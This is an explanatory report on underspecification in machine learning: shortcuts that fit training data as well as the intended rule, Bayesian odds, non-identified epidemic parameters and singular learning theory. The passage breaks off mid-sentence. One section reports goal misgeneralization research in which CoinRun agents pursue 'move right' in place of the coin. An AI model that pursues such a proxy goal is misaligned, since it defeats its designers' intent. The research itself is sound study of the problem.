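# When a shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well: underspecification in machine learning

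## What it means for a shortcut and the intended rule to fit equally well

A machine learning system is underspecified when its training data and the usual test scores don't determine which of several rules it has learned. This happens because engineers don't write the rule themselves. They collect examples labelled with the right answers and run a procedure that searches for a rule matching those answers, and often many rules match. One may be the rule the engineers intended, while another may rely on a coincidence in the examples and fail when the coincidence no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the stock example of a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass. A network that detects grass would get nearly all photographs like these right but would miss a cow on a beach.

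### Two rules for strings of parentheses

An example simpler than photographs shows the problem more clearly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small neural networks to label strings of parentheses True or False. Suppose the intended rule is proper nesting, meaning that each closing parenthesis closes an earlier opening one and none is left open at the end. The shortcut is to label a string True whenever it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones, regardless of their order.

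Both rules can be checked by hand by reading the string from left to right and keeping a running count, adding one for each "(" and subtracting one for each ")". The shortcut requires only that the count end at zero. The intended rule also requires that it never drop below zero. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The shortcut is o(n) = c(n), and the intended rule adds o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

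| String | Running count | Equal numbers (shortcut) | Properly nested (intended) | Can occur in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | yes |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | True | True | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | yes |
| `)))(` | −1, −2, −3, −2 | False | False | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | no |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | no |

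Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so the correct labels never favour one rule over the other. A string such as `())(` would be a distinguishing example, because the shortcut gives True and the intended rule gives False. The rules can disagree only in this way, because a properly nested string always has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

Examples that distinguish the two rules are common. They make up 4 of the 16 possible strings of length four, and 167,960 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, or about one in six. They are missing from the training data because Li and colleagues discarded every randomly generated False example that had equal numbers. Real datasets can reach a similar state by accident, as with the cows.

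Other rules fit too. "True if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and the first symbol opens" also labels every training string correctly. It differs from the nesting rule on `())(`, which it labels True, and from the equal-count rule on `))((`, which it labels False. One can invent endlessly many such rules. The strings don't make nesting the correct one either. Li and colleagues score their models against it by convention, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

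### Training, testing and chance

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The smallest networks that Li and colleagues trained have about 53,000 of them. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. On the parentheses data, a network that computes the shortcut reaches the same training loss as an equally confident network that computes the intended rule, so the two fit the data equally well.

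Low training loss alone proves little, since a model could in principle store the training strings one by one and fail on everything else. Engineers therefore test the model on a held-out set of examples that it never trains on. This test catches memorising but not the shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data.

That source is the training distribution, the process that generates the examples. In the parentheses task, half the strings it generates are properly nested and half have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, all of even length up to 40. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. The string `())(` is outside the support and has probability zero, so drawing more strings from the same distribution never produces it. Testing on new strings from the training distribution is called testing in distribution,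 and testing on strings from another source is called testing out of distribution. Li and colleagues tested out of distribution on 1,000 strings with equal numbers and bad nesting, each one a distinguishing example. Such an evaluation, built to probe behaviour that an in-distribution test set does not check, is called a stress test.

Models with equal loss can give different answers, even on the data they were trained on. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a training set of 100 points on which four different linear classifiers all achieve the best accuracy possible for a linear classifier. Each gets a different 25 points wrong, and any two of them disagree on 50 points. Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity. They prove that when there are only two possible labels, the share of points on which two classifiers disagree is at most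 the sum of their error rates, since they can disagree on a point only if one of them is wrong. In the example the limit is 50%, and every pair of classifiers reaches it.

The same limit applies to the parentheses. Both rules have an error rate of zero, so the limit is zero and they cannot disagree on any training string. An exact tie is a stronger condition than equal loss, because it also requires the same prediction on every input in the support of the training distribution. An auditor can detect predictive multiplicity in the training data by counting the people to whom equally accurate models give conflicting predictions. An exact tie can't be detected from the training data, because the rules differ only on inputs that the training distribution never produces.

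Which rule a network learns depends partly on chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds produce different networks. Many current systems are trained twice, first on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then on a smaller one for a particular task (fine-tuning). An experimenter can then start every run from the same pretrained weights and vary only the fine-tuning seed, as D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* for image models pretrained on 300 million pictures.

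Which rule a network learns does not depend on chance alone, since some rules may be easier for it to reach than others. Bayesian statistics describes such a preference with a prior, the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. The posterior is the probability after seeing the data. It is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the observed data, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Most engineers never write down a prior for a neural network, but their choice of architecture partly serves as one. Researchers call all the assumptions that a model brings to its data its inductive bias.

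### The definition of underspecification

The term "underspecification" in its present sense comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines a machine learning pipeline as the full procedure engineers follow to train and validate a predictor (a trained model). A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance.

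The 2020 preprint of the same study puts this in symbols. Let F be the set of all predictors that the chosen type of model can express, and let P be the training distribution. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on an example drawn from P:

R_P(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where x is an input, y its right answer and ℓ the loss on that one example. Now collect all the predictors whose risk is close to the best attainable into a set F\*. The pipeline returns one member of F\*. Since the held-out test set only estimates R_P, it cannot rank the members against each other, and whatever does the choosing has to be something else.

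For the parentheses, F is everything that a network of the given size can compute. F\* contains networks that count, check nesting, or use the rule about the first symbol, and presumably many with no simple description. All have a risk near zero.

Under this definition, underspecification is a property of the pipeline. A single trained network has one definite behaviour on every string, including `())(`, but the pipeline leaves open which network it will produce. Engineers can therefore make a pipeline less underspecified without changing the model, for instance by adding a stress test to the validation step and rejecting networks that fail it. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

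A large F\* is also harmless unless its members differ on inputs that will occur in use. If no input will ever have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, the counting network is as good as the nesting one.

Two photograph classifiers almost never have exactly the same risk, so we have to decide how large a difference still counts as a tie. Marx and colleagues set an error tolerance ε and treat as competitors all models whose training error exceeds the best model's by no more than ε. The size of the resulting set depends on ε. The question of what counts as a tie does not come up in the parentheses task, which is much of the reason the task is a useful illustration.

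### Structural failures and underspecified failures

A model can also fail in use because a shortcut predicts better than the intended rule, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure and distinguish from a tie. In their example, doctors often mark suspicious spots on the skin with surgical ink, so in clinical photographs ink appears more often next to cancers than next to harmless moles. Because the ink shows that a doctor was worried, a model that uses both the ink and the look of the spot will predict better on new photographs from the same clinics than a model that uses the look alone. Any effective training procedure will therefore pick up the ink, and every run should show the same defect, whatever the seed. The issue extends beyond research prototypes. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a melanoma-recognition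 network that was already approved as a medical device for the European market.

In the ink case, the intended rule is not in F\* because it scores worse than the shortcut on the test. A better optimiser or a larger sample of the same photographs would not change that, so engineers have to change the data or the objective.

In an underspecified failure, the intended rule does as well as the shortcut, so it is in F\* and the pipeline could have returned it. Runs may then differ. One seed may yield a network that checks nesting and another a network that counts, with matching test scores. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) sums up a way to detect this. Researchers train the same model several times with small changes, usually only to the random starting weights, confirm that the copies score about the same on the test set, and compare them on a stress test. If the stress-test results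 vary much more than the test scores, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

Even if training runs with different seeds all fail in the same way, the failure may not be structural, because an architecture can consistently favor the shortcut when both rules fit equally well. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and location fit the training pictures equally well. A standard fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. A convolutional network, whose design treats all positions in a picture alike, could not have taken that shortcut. Agreement between seeds is therefore only a hint of structural failure, and the test is whether the shortcut scores better than the intended rule in distribution.

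From here on, this report covers the underspecified kind, where the model could have learned the intended rule without losing test score, and something other than the score determined whether it did. Many practical cases will fall between the two kinds, with a shortcut that does slightly better or slightly worse than the intended rule in distribution.

### Older relatives

Statisticians knew a version of the problem well before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, observed that many different equations in a class often reach about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour says he noticed only after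 finishing his own study that Breiman had already done a small version of it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, still uses the name, defining it as the existence of many different but equally good models.

Breiman was worried about explanation. If 32 solutions predict equally well but each gives a different picture of which variables matter, a statistician can't justify trusting any one picture. Underspecification raises a similar worry about behaviour, because the equally good models give different answers to new inputs. D'Amour compares it to a lack of identification in causal inference, where several causal models are compatible with the same observations, though he calls the analogy inexact.

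In their account of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data and fails on data unlike it. This definition doesn't depend on whether the intended rule would have scored as well. The ink and the counting rule are both shortcuts by this definition, but only the counting rule fits the training data as well as the intended rule.

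## Why more data of the same kind cannot tell the two rules apart

When a shortcut fits the training distribution exactly as well as the intended rule, more examples from that distribution cannot show which rule is the intended one. Engineers usually respond to a model's mistakes by collecting more training examples, which works when the mistakes come from having too few.

### The likelihood ratio

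Suppose a learner starts with only two hypotheses, the shortcut S and the intended rule I. Each gives a probability to every possible label y of an input x, written p_S(y | x) and p_I(y | x). After n labelled examples, Bayes' rule puts the odds between them at

P(S | data) / P(I | data) = P(S) / P(I) × [p_S(y₁ | x₁) / p_I(y₁ | x₁)] × … × [p_S(yₙ | xₙ) / p_I(yₙ | xₙ)].

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. Each of the others is a likelihood ratio, the probability one rule gives to an observed label divided by the probability the other rule gives it. The chance of drawing the input is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels. If the two rules give the same probabilities on every input in the support, each likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds for any n.

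Suppose that in the parentheses task the prior odds are 4 to 1 for the shortcut, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that annotators mislabel 1% of strings, and that both rules give probability 0.99 to the label they compute and 0.01 to the other. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.99 for a correctly labelled training string and 0.01/0.01 for a mislabelled one, so it is always 1. After a million training strings, about 10,000 of them mislabelled, the odds are still 4 to 1.

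Suppose we add one distinguishing example, the string `())(` with the label False. That label has probability 0.99 under the intended rule and 0.01 under the shortcut, so the odds move by a factor of 99 towards the intended rule. They are now 99 to 4 in its favour, a probability of about 96%. A second such example raises the probability to 99.96%. Even if the prior odds had been a million to one for the shortcut, four distinguishing examples would have made them 96 to 1 for the intended rule. A single example can mislead, because the annotator mislabels `())(` 1% of the time, and the odds for the shortcut then rise to 396 to 1.

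The million ordinary examples still eliminate rules that differ from the intended one inside the support. A rule that checks nesting correctly only in strings of up to 20 symbols, for example, would soon fit the data worse than both the shortcut and the intended rule. But the examples eliminate neither of those two.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, doesn't calculate a posterior, so the factor of 99 describes an ideal learner. But two equally confident networks, one computing each rule, will still have the same training loss however many examples of the same kind are added. Extra examples might change which rule the network learns by changing the course of training. That effect wouldn't depend on which rule the designers intended, because the dataset would have had the same examples and labels if they had intended the counting rule.

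This argument holds only if the distinguishing examples have probability zero, as they do in the parentheses task. Suppose instead that one photograph in 100,000 shows a cow on a beach. A collection of 10,000 photographs then has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a collection of a million will include about ten. In this case more data helps if the learner treats those ten as evidence about which rule is right, but a large network might just memorize them as exceptions.

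### Why held-out validation fails too

A held-out set from the same distribution can't separate the tied rules either, however large it is. A larger test set ordinarily reduces the sampling error in the measured difference between two models, but in an exact tie that difference is zero on every test set the distribution could produce.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that engineers can't use in-distribution scores to choose a model for out-of-distribution use without further assumptions, contrary to some earlier suggestions. They describe the problem as a gap between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. They also argue that robust models often need task-specific knowledge that won't emerge from scaling up data and architectures. That is correct for an exact tie, but too strong as a general claim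 about scaling, because a dataset a hundred times larger usually has to draw on new sources, which may include beach examples that tell the two rules apart.

### An epidemic with two possible futures

The problem does not require a neural network, or even a wrong model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* illustrates it with the standard equations for an epidemic, applied to data simulated from those same equations. A population of N people consists of S susceptible, I infected and R recovered:

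dS/dt = −β(I/N)S,  dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,  dR/dt = I/D.

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The task is to estimate both from early counts of infected people and then forecast the rest of the epidemic. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate only this rate from the early counts, and many pairs of β and D produce the same rate.

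Compare a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 to one with β = 0.6 and D = 2. The first grows at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day, and the second at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 a day, so that in both cases infections double about every seven days. Their peaks are very different. Infections stop rising when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). The product βD is the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start, 2 for the first disease and 1.2 for the second. To find how many are infected at that moment, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(βD·S), and integrate from the start, where I is near 0 and S is near N. The result is

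I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/(βD),

and putting in S/N = 1/(βD) gives the share infected at the peak:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

For the first disease this is 1 − (1 + 0.693)/2, or about 15%. For the second it is 1 − (1 + 0.182)/1.2, or about 1.5%. In a city of a million people, about 153,000 would be ill at once under one forecast and about 15,000 under the other.

The tie is very close but not exact, because the susceptible population shrinks a little faster under the second disease. If the city starts with ten infected people, the equations give about 200 infected on day 30 for both diseases, with a difference of roughly one person. By day 50 the figures are about 1,475 and 1,410. A more thorough count of the first month would hardly help a forecaster tell the diseases apart. Much later counts would, but by then the forecast would be less useful.

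The starting point of the fitting procedure therefore determines the forecast. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent from different starting values of D and got widely varying epidemics, some with peaks orders of magnitude apart. Changing the distribution from which they drew the starting values changed the distribution of forecasts. Epidemiologists resolve this ambiguity with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

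### Parameters that data cannot identify

Statisticians call quantities like D in the early epidemic non-identified. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) defines a parameter as non-identified when the likelihood doesn't depend on it once the other parameters are known. Data then add nothing to prior knowledge about it. According to the same work, many analysts overlook this and report interval estimates for such parameters anyway.

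The prior matters less and less as data accumulate on an identified quantity. Two forecasters who start with different opinions about the growth rate will agree closely after a few weeks of good counts. But suppose both accept a growth rate of 0.1 a day, and one gives the long-lasting disease an 80% chance and the short one 20%, while the other reverses the figures. Their expected peaks are 12.6% and 4.2% of the population. No amount of early data will bring these closer, because it does not change the odds either forecaster gives the two diseases.

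Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show how data can still inform a non-identified parameter indirectly, when prior opinion ties it to a parameter that the data do identify. A forecaster who believes that slow-growing diseases usually have long infectious periods will raise the estimate of D after seeing slow growth. But once the growth rate is known, the forecaster is left with a prior opinion about D among diseases that grow at that rate, and further early counts do not change it.

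### The coin at the right-hand end

The best-known exact tie of this kind in machine learning comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on the game with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. "Move right" had earned as much reward in training as "go to the coin". Other rules, such as heading for the wall, would have done as well, but further experiments favoured "move right" as the explanation.

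A computer generated the levels, so the agents trained on a great variety of layouts. More such levels would not have taught them to go for the coin, because its position never varied. But when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find the coin anywhere in the level.

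That result doesn't carry over to every task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the reward was a piece of cheese. At first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When its position varied within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An ideal Bayesian learner would have needed only a few such mazes to stop doing so.

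A simpler version of the game is a corridor of ten squares, with the coin on square 10 and the agent on any square from 1 to 9. In all nine situations, "move right" and "go to the coin" produce the same move. If the coin could be on any square and the agent on any other, there would be 90 situations, and the two policies would disagree in the 45 where the coin is to the agent's left. Training covers only 9 of the 90, even if those 9 are repeated a million times.

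Levine (2026) poses an open problem based on the one-dimensional version in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play, with the coin in a random position in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability, over the random starting weights, that the trained network moves right in a situation where the two policies disagree. The answer may depend on ε, the network's width (the number of units in its hidden layer) and how the inputs are encoded.

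For linear policies, which move right when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, Levine reports a mathematical result that the input encoding determines which rule is learned, regardless of the starting weights. For example, suppose the only input in the corridor is the coin's position minus the agent's. In training it is always positive and the correct move is always to the right, so with enough training the weight becomes positive, whatever its starting value. When the coin is behind the agent, the input is negative and the agent correctly turns left. Now suppose the policy receives the two positions as separate numbers. Both are positive, training pushes both weights above zero, and the agent moves right wherever the coin is. The training episodes were the same in both cases, and a million more like them would have the same effect.

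The standard infinite-width approximations of a network give the same answer as the linear case, under certain conditions on how training converges. For finite-width networks, the problem was still open in September 2026 at every value of ε, including the exact tie at ε = 0, even with only two hidden units.

### Ties that more data can break

When engineers say two models perform equally well, they often don't mean an exact tie, and in that case more data may make a difference.

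Models that are equally accurate may have different losses. Suppose two classifiers are right on every example, but one gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 1.1 on each example, so after 100 examples the odds in favour of the first have grown by a factor of nearly 14,000. Hongmin Li's *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a classifier with two input features. One always matches the label, and the other, the shortcut, matches it most of the time. Any weighted sum that gives the reliable feature more weight is right on every training example. But the usual training loss also rewards confidence, and a little weight on the shortcut adds confidence on most examples. Li proves that, with a penalty on large weights, training gives the shortcut a positive weight smaller than the reliable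 feature's. A classifier with perfect accuracy can therefore still use the shortcut. In this model that causes no errors even where the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, though the classifier is less confident there.

Two models may instead have the same average loss while making different predictions. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this case to explain why Bayesian methods often report near-certainty about evolutionary trees that can't all be correct. Their simplest example is a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds is therefore about 0.405 times the surplus of heads over tails, which follows a random walk. The surplus averages zero, but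 its typical size grows as √n, where n is the number of tosses. A surplus of 12 either way is enough to give one hypothesis a probability above 99%, and the typical surplus after a million tosses is about 1,000.

The posterior becomes more extreme as the tosses accumulate, rather than settling near 50%. Yang and Zhu calculate that it lies between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, in 9% of datasets of 10,000 and in 0.9% of datasets of a million. The 40% and 60% hypotheses each come out ahead half the time, so two researchers with a million tosses each have an even chance of reaching opposite conclusions, both with near-certainty. More data would change nothing in an exact tie, but here they increase confidence in a choice determined by luck.

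Marx and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that are equally accurate but get different points wrong. If their predictions all had the same confidence, drawing more points in the same proportions would make the odds between any two classifiers wander as they did for the coin. D'Amour and colleagues derive a similar result for simplified networks whose first-layer weights stay random. In the limit of large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random weights have the same error on fresh data, yet their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged.

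If one model is slightly closer to the truth, the random walk drifts in its favour. *An inferential measure of dependence between two systems using Bayesian model comparison* (2024) shows that the log odds for that model then grow roughly in proportion to n. This holds even if neither model is correct, and *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) proves that the odds in favour of the closer one grow exponentially. Since the drift grows as n and the noise only as √n, enough data will identify the closer model.

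Even when one hypothesis is better, it can take many tosses to identify it reliably. When Yang and Zhu replace the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is closer to the truth, the drift is about 0.0074 per toss. After 1,000 tosses the drift totals 7.4, while the noise is typically 11.5, and the worse hypothesis has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. After 10,000 tosses the drift is 74 and the noise is 36. The chance of being this confident in the worse hypothesis stays above 1% until about 11,600 tosses.

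The shortcut may also score better than the intended rule. In a second version of Li's model, both features are imperfect, and the shortcut's correlation with the label is higher by Δ, so its error rate is lower by Δ/2. Someone who picks whichever feature makes fewer errors on n training examples will pick the shortcut with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8). If the error rates differ by five percentage points (Δ = 0.1), this bound is 99.8% with 5,000 examples. If they differ by half a point, reaching the same bound takes 500,000 examples. In this case, more data of the same kind make the wrong choice more certain, which is the structural failure seen with the ink markings.

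All these calculations except the epidemic one compare fixed rules with no adjustable parameters. Yang and Zhu also consider a fair coin where one hypothesis allows any bias between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other allows any bias between 0 and 1. The best prediction is the same under both, but the posterior for the narrower hypothesis rises from 50% to about 83% because it concentrates five times as much prior probability around the truth. A neural network has many adjustable parameters, and singular learning theory predicts how the volume of parameter space around each rule can shift the odds even when the rules fit the data exactly equally well.

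## What singular learning theory predicts when the losses are equal

The likelihood argument treats the shortcut and the intended rule as two separate hypotheses, but in a neural network each rule corresponds to a region of weight settings that compute it exactly or nearly so. The probability of a rule is the total probability of its region, so a rule that the network can compute in many ways gets more probability than one that works only at a few precise settings. As data accumulate, each region shrinks, and one may shrink faster than the other.

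The effect appears even with a single parameter, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. Suppose one hypothesis fixes that chance at 50%, while another allows any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely beforehand. The coin is fair, so both hypotheses contain the best prediction. If the odds start even and exactly half the tosses land heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 25 to 1 for the fixed hypothesis after 1,000 tosses and about 800 to 1 after a million. More tosses rule out values such as 0.45 and 0.52, which the flexible hypothesis includes. Its range of plausible values narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so the odds grow in proportion to √n. In the earlier comparison between a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and a range of 0 to 1, the odds stopped at about 5 to 1 because both ranges of plausible values narrowed at the same rate.

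Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, extends this calculation to neural networks. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every parameter setting gives a different function and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a nonzero rate. Neural networks fail both conditions. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Watanabe's theory covers such models, which he calls singular.

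### How fast a region shrinks

Take a weight setting w\* that has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. Choose a small tolerance ε, collect all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w\* by less than ε, and call their total prior probability V(ε). As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give an equivalent definition based on halving the tolerance. When m is 1, each halving divides the volume by 2^λ, so a solution with λ = 10 loses all but one part in 1,024 of its volume, and a solution with λ = 12 all but one part in 4,096.

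A few simple loss functions, each with its minimum at zero, show how λ behaves. The fourth comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026).

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | an interval of length 2√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | an interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| u² + v² | a disc of area πε | 1 | 1 |
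| (u + v)² | a strip of width proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | a cross with area proportional to √ε · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing. The loss (u + v)² has two parameters but λ = 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. If the smallest parentheses networks, with about 53,000 weights, were regular, their λ would be about 26,500, but redundancy among the weights can make the actual value far lower.

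### From volume to odds

The posterior weight of a region U, before normalisation, is

Z(U) = ∫_U exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n training examples and φ is the prior density. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing, because the exponential is then tiny. So Z(U) is roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(w\*)) times V(1/n), the prior volume at tolerance 1/n. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of Z(U), which gives Watanabe's expansion:

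F = n·Lₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

The first term is the total training loss at the best setting in the region. The second is a penalty for the region's shrinkage, and the third slightly reduces the total when the multiplicity is above 1. O(1) covers everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the constant c, the prior density near w\* and sampling variation. Logarithms are natural, so losses are in nats.

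For two regions A and B, the log odds are the difference between their free energies:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n − (m_B − m_A) log log n + O(1).

If A and B fit the training data equally well, the first term vanishes and (λ_B − λ_A) log n becomes the leading term. The posterior then moves towards the region with the lower λ, which Wang and Murfet call internal model selection.

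Suppose A has λ = 10 and B has λ = 12. The odds in favour of A grow as n², so going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies them by a million. The bounded terms determine the starting odds. If the prior favours B so heavily that B leads by 1,000 to 1 at a thousand examples, the odds are even at about 32,000 examples, and A leads by 1,000 to 1 at a million examples.

### Why the likelihood argument still holds

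The two best settings, w_A and w_B, still assign the same likelihood to every training example, but the extra examples carry information about nearby settings, whose predictions are slightly off.

With a thousand examples, a neighbour keeps much of its posterior weight only if its average loss is within about 0.001 of the minimum. With a million examples, the margin is about 0.000001. Shrinking the margin a thousandfold divides the volume of A by 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, and the volume of B by 10³⁶, which gives the million-fold shift. The shift favours whichever rule has the lower λ, shortcut or intended. The counting rule for parentheses looks simpler to a person than the nesting rule, but λ depends on how a particular network computes each rule, so researchers have to measure it.

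The shift also depends on a loss that scores probabilities. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses a cruder likelihood, which is 1 if the network classifies every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. Under it, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 51% counts as much as one that gives it 99%. Two functions that both fit the data then keep their prior odds, as in the list of two rules, however many examples of the same kind are added.

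### Equal λ, and nearly equal losses

If the two regions have the same λ, the odds increasingly favor the one with the larger multiplicity m as n grows. The losses (u + v)² and u²v² both have λ = 1/2, but the second has m = 2, so its odds grow in proportion to log n, doubling only once between a thousand examples and a million. If the multiplicities are also equal, the odds stop changing systematically with n, and their level depends on the prior and the shape of each region, as with the 5 to 1 odds for the two ranges of coin bias.

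A small difference in loss eventually outweighs any difference in λ, because n grows faster than log n. Suppose the simpler rule has λ = 10 and an average loss 0.0001 higher than that of a rule with λ = 12. The penalty for its higher loss is n/10,000 and the advantage from its lower λ is 2 log n, which are equal at about 250,000 examples. The posterior favours the simpler rule below that number and the better-fitting rule above it.

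When two rules have the same average loss but make different predictions, the log odds between them depend on both λ and the random walk that Yang and Zhu studied. For their 40% and 60% coins, the random walk typically moves the log odds about 13 in either direction after 1,000 tosses and about 405 after a million, while a λ gap of 2 contributes 13.8 and 27.6. The preference for simplicity therefore matters at a thousand examples but is small relative to the noise at a million. In an exact tie there is no random walk, so only the log n term grows.

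### What λ leaves out

Since L is an average over the training distribution, inputs outside the support don't affect λ. Two networks can have the same λ and disagree on `())(`, or have very different λ and agree on it. Watanabe also proved that the expected error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With a thousand examples, that would be 0.010 for λ = 10 and 0.012 for λ = 12. Researchers associate a low λ with good generalisation because of this result, but it only covers fresh examples from the training distribution, where the shortcut does no worse than the intended rule. Changing that distribution also changes λ, and engineers can exploit this.

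The two rules may also not lie in separate valleys of the loss. In an invented example, the loss is u²v⁴, which is zero wherever u = 0 or v = 0, so its minima form two crossing lines. The network computes the intended rule along the line u = 0 and the shortcut along the line v = 0. Away from the crossing, the loss rises as the square of the distance from the first line and as the fourth power of the distance from the second, so λ is 1/2 for the intended rule and 1/4 for the shortcut. The posterior odds in favour of the shortcut therefore grow in proportion to n^(1/4), which is an increase of about 5.6 times between a thousand examples and a million. Because the lines cross, a network could move from one rule to the other without its loss rising. The training loss then has no barrier between the two regions, so we have to draw the boundary by what the network does on distinguishing examples.

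The same network may also implement one rule in several ways, with different λ. As n grows, the implementation with the lowest λ comes to dominate the rule's total weight.

Many classification tasks also have no best setting w\*. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If a network's output s is the log odds it gives the correct label, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.0067 at s = 5 and 0.000045 at s = 10 and never reaches zero. When the labels are never wrong, as in the parentheses data, a network that already classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs. The theory assumes that the parameters are bounded and that the prior is positive and smooth at the minimum, but bounding the parameters here puts the minimum on the boundary.

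Random label noise or a penalty on large weights gives the loss a finite minimum. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, for example, the best output is log 99, or about 4.6, which a network can reach. Ji and colleagues instead measure how far a modified network's predictions diverge from those of the trained network, which makes the trained network an exact minimum.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

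Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with thousands of weights. The standard method, which researchers introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), relies on the fact that a region's λ determines how high the loss rises, on average, when the weights jitter around w\*. The estimate is

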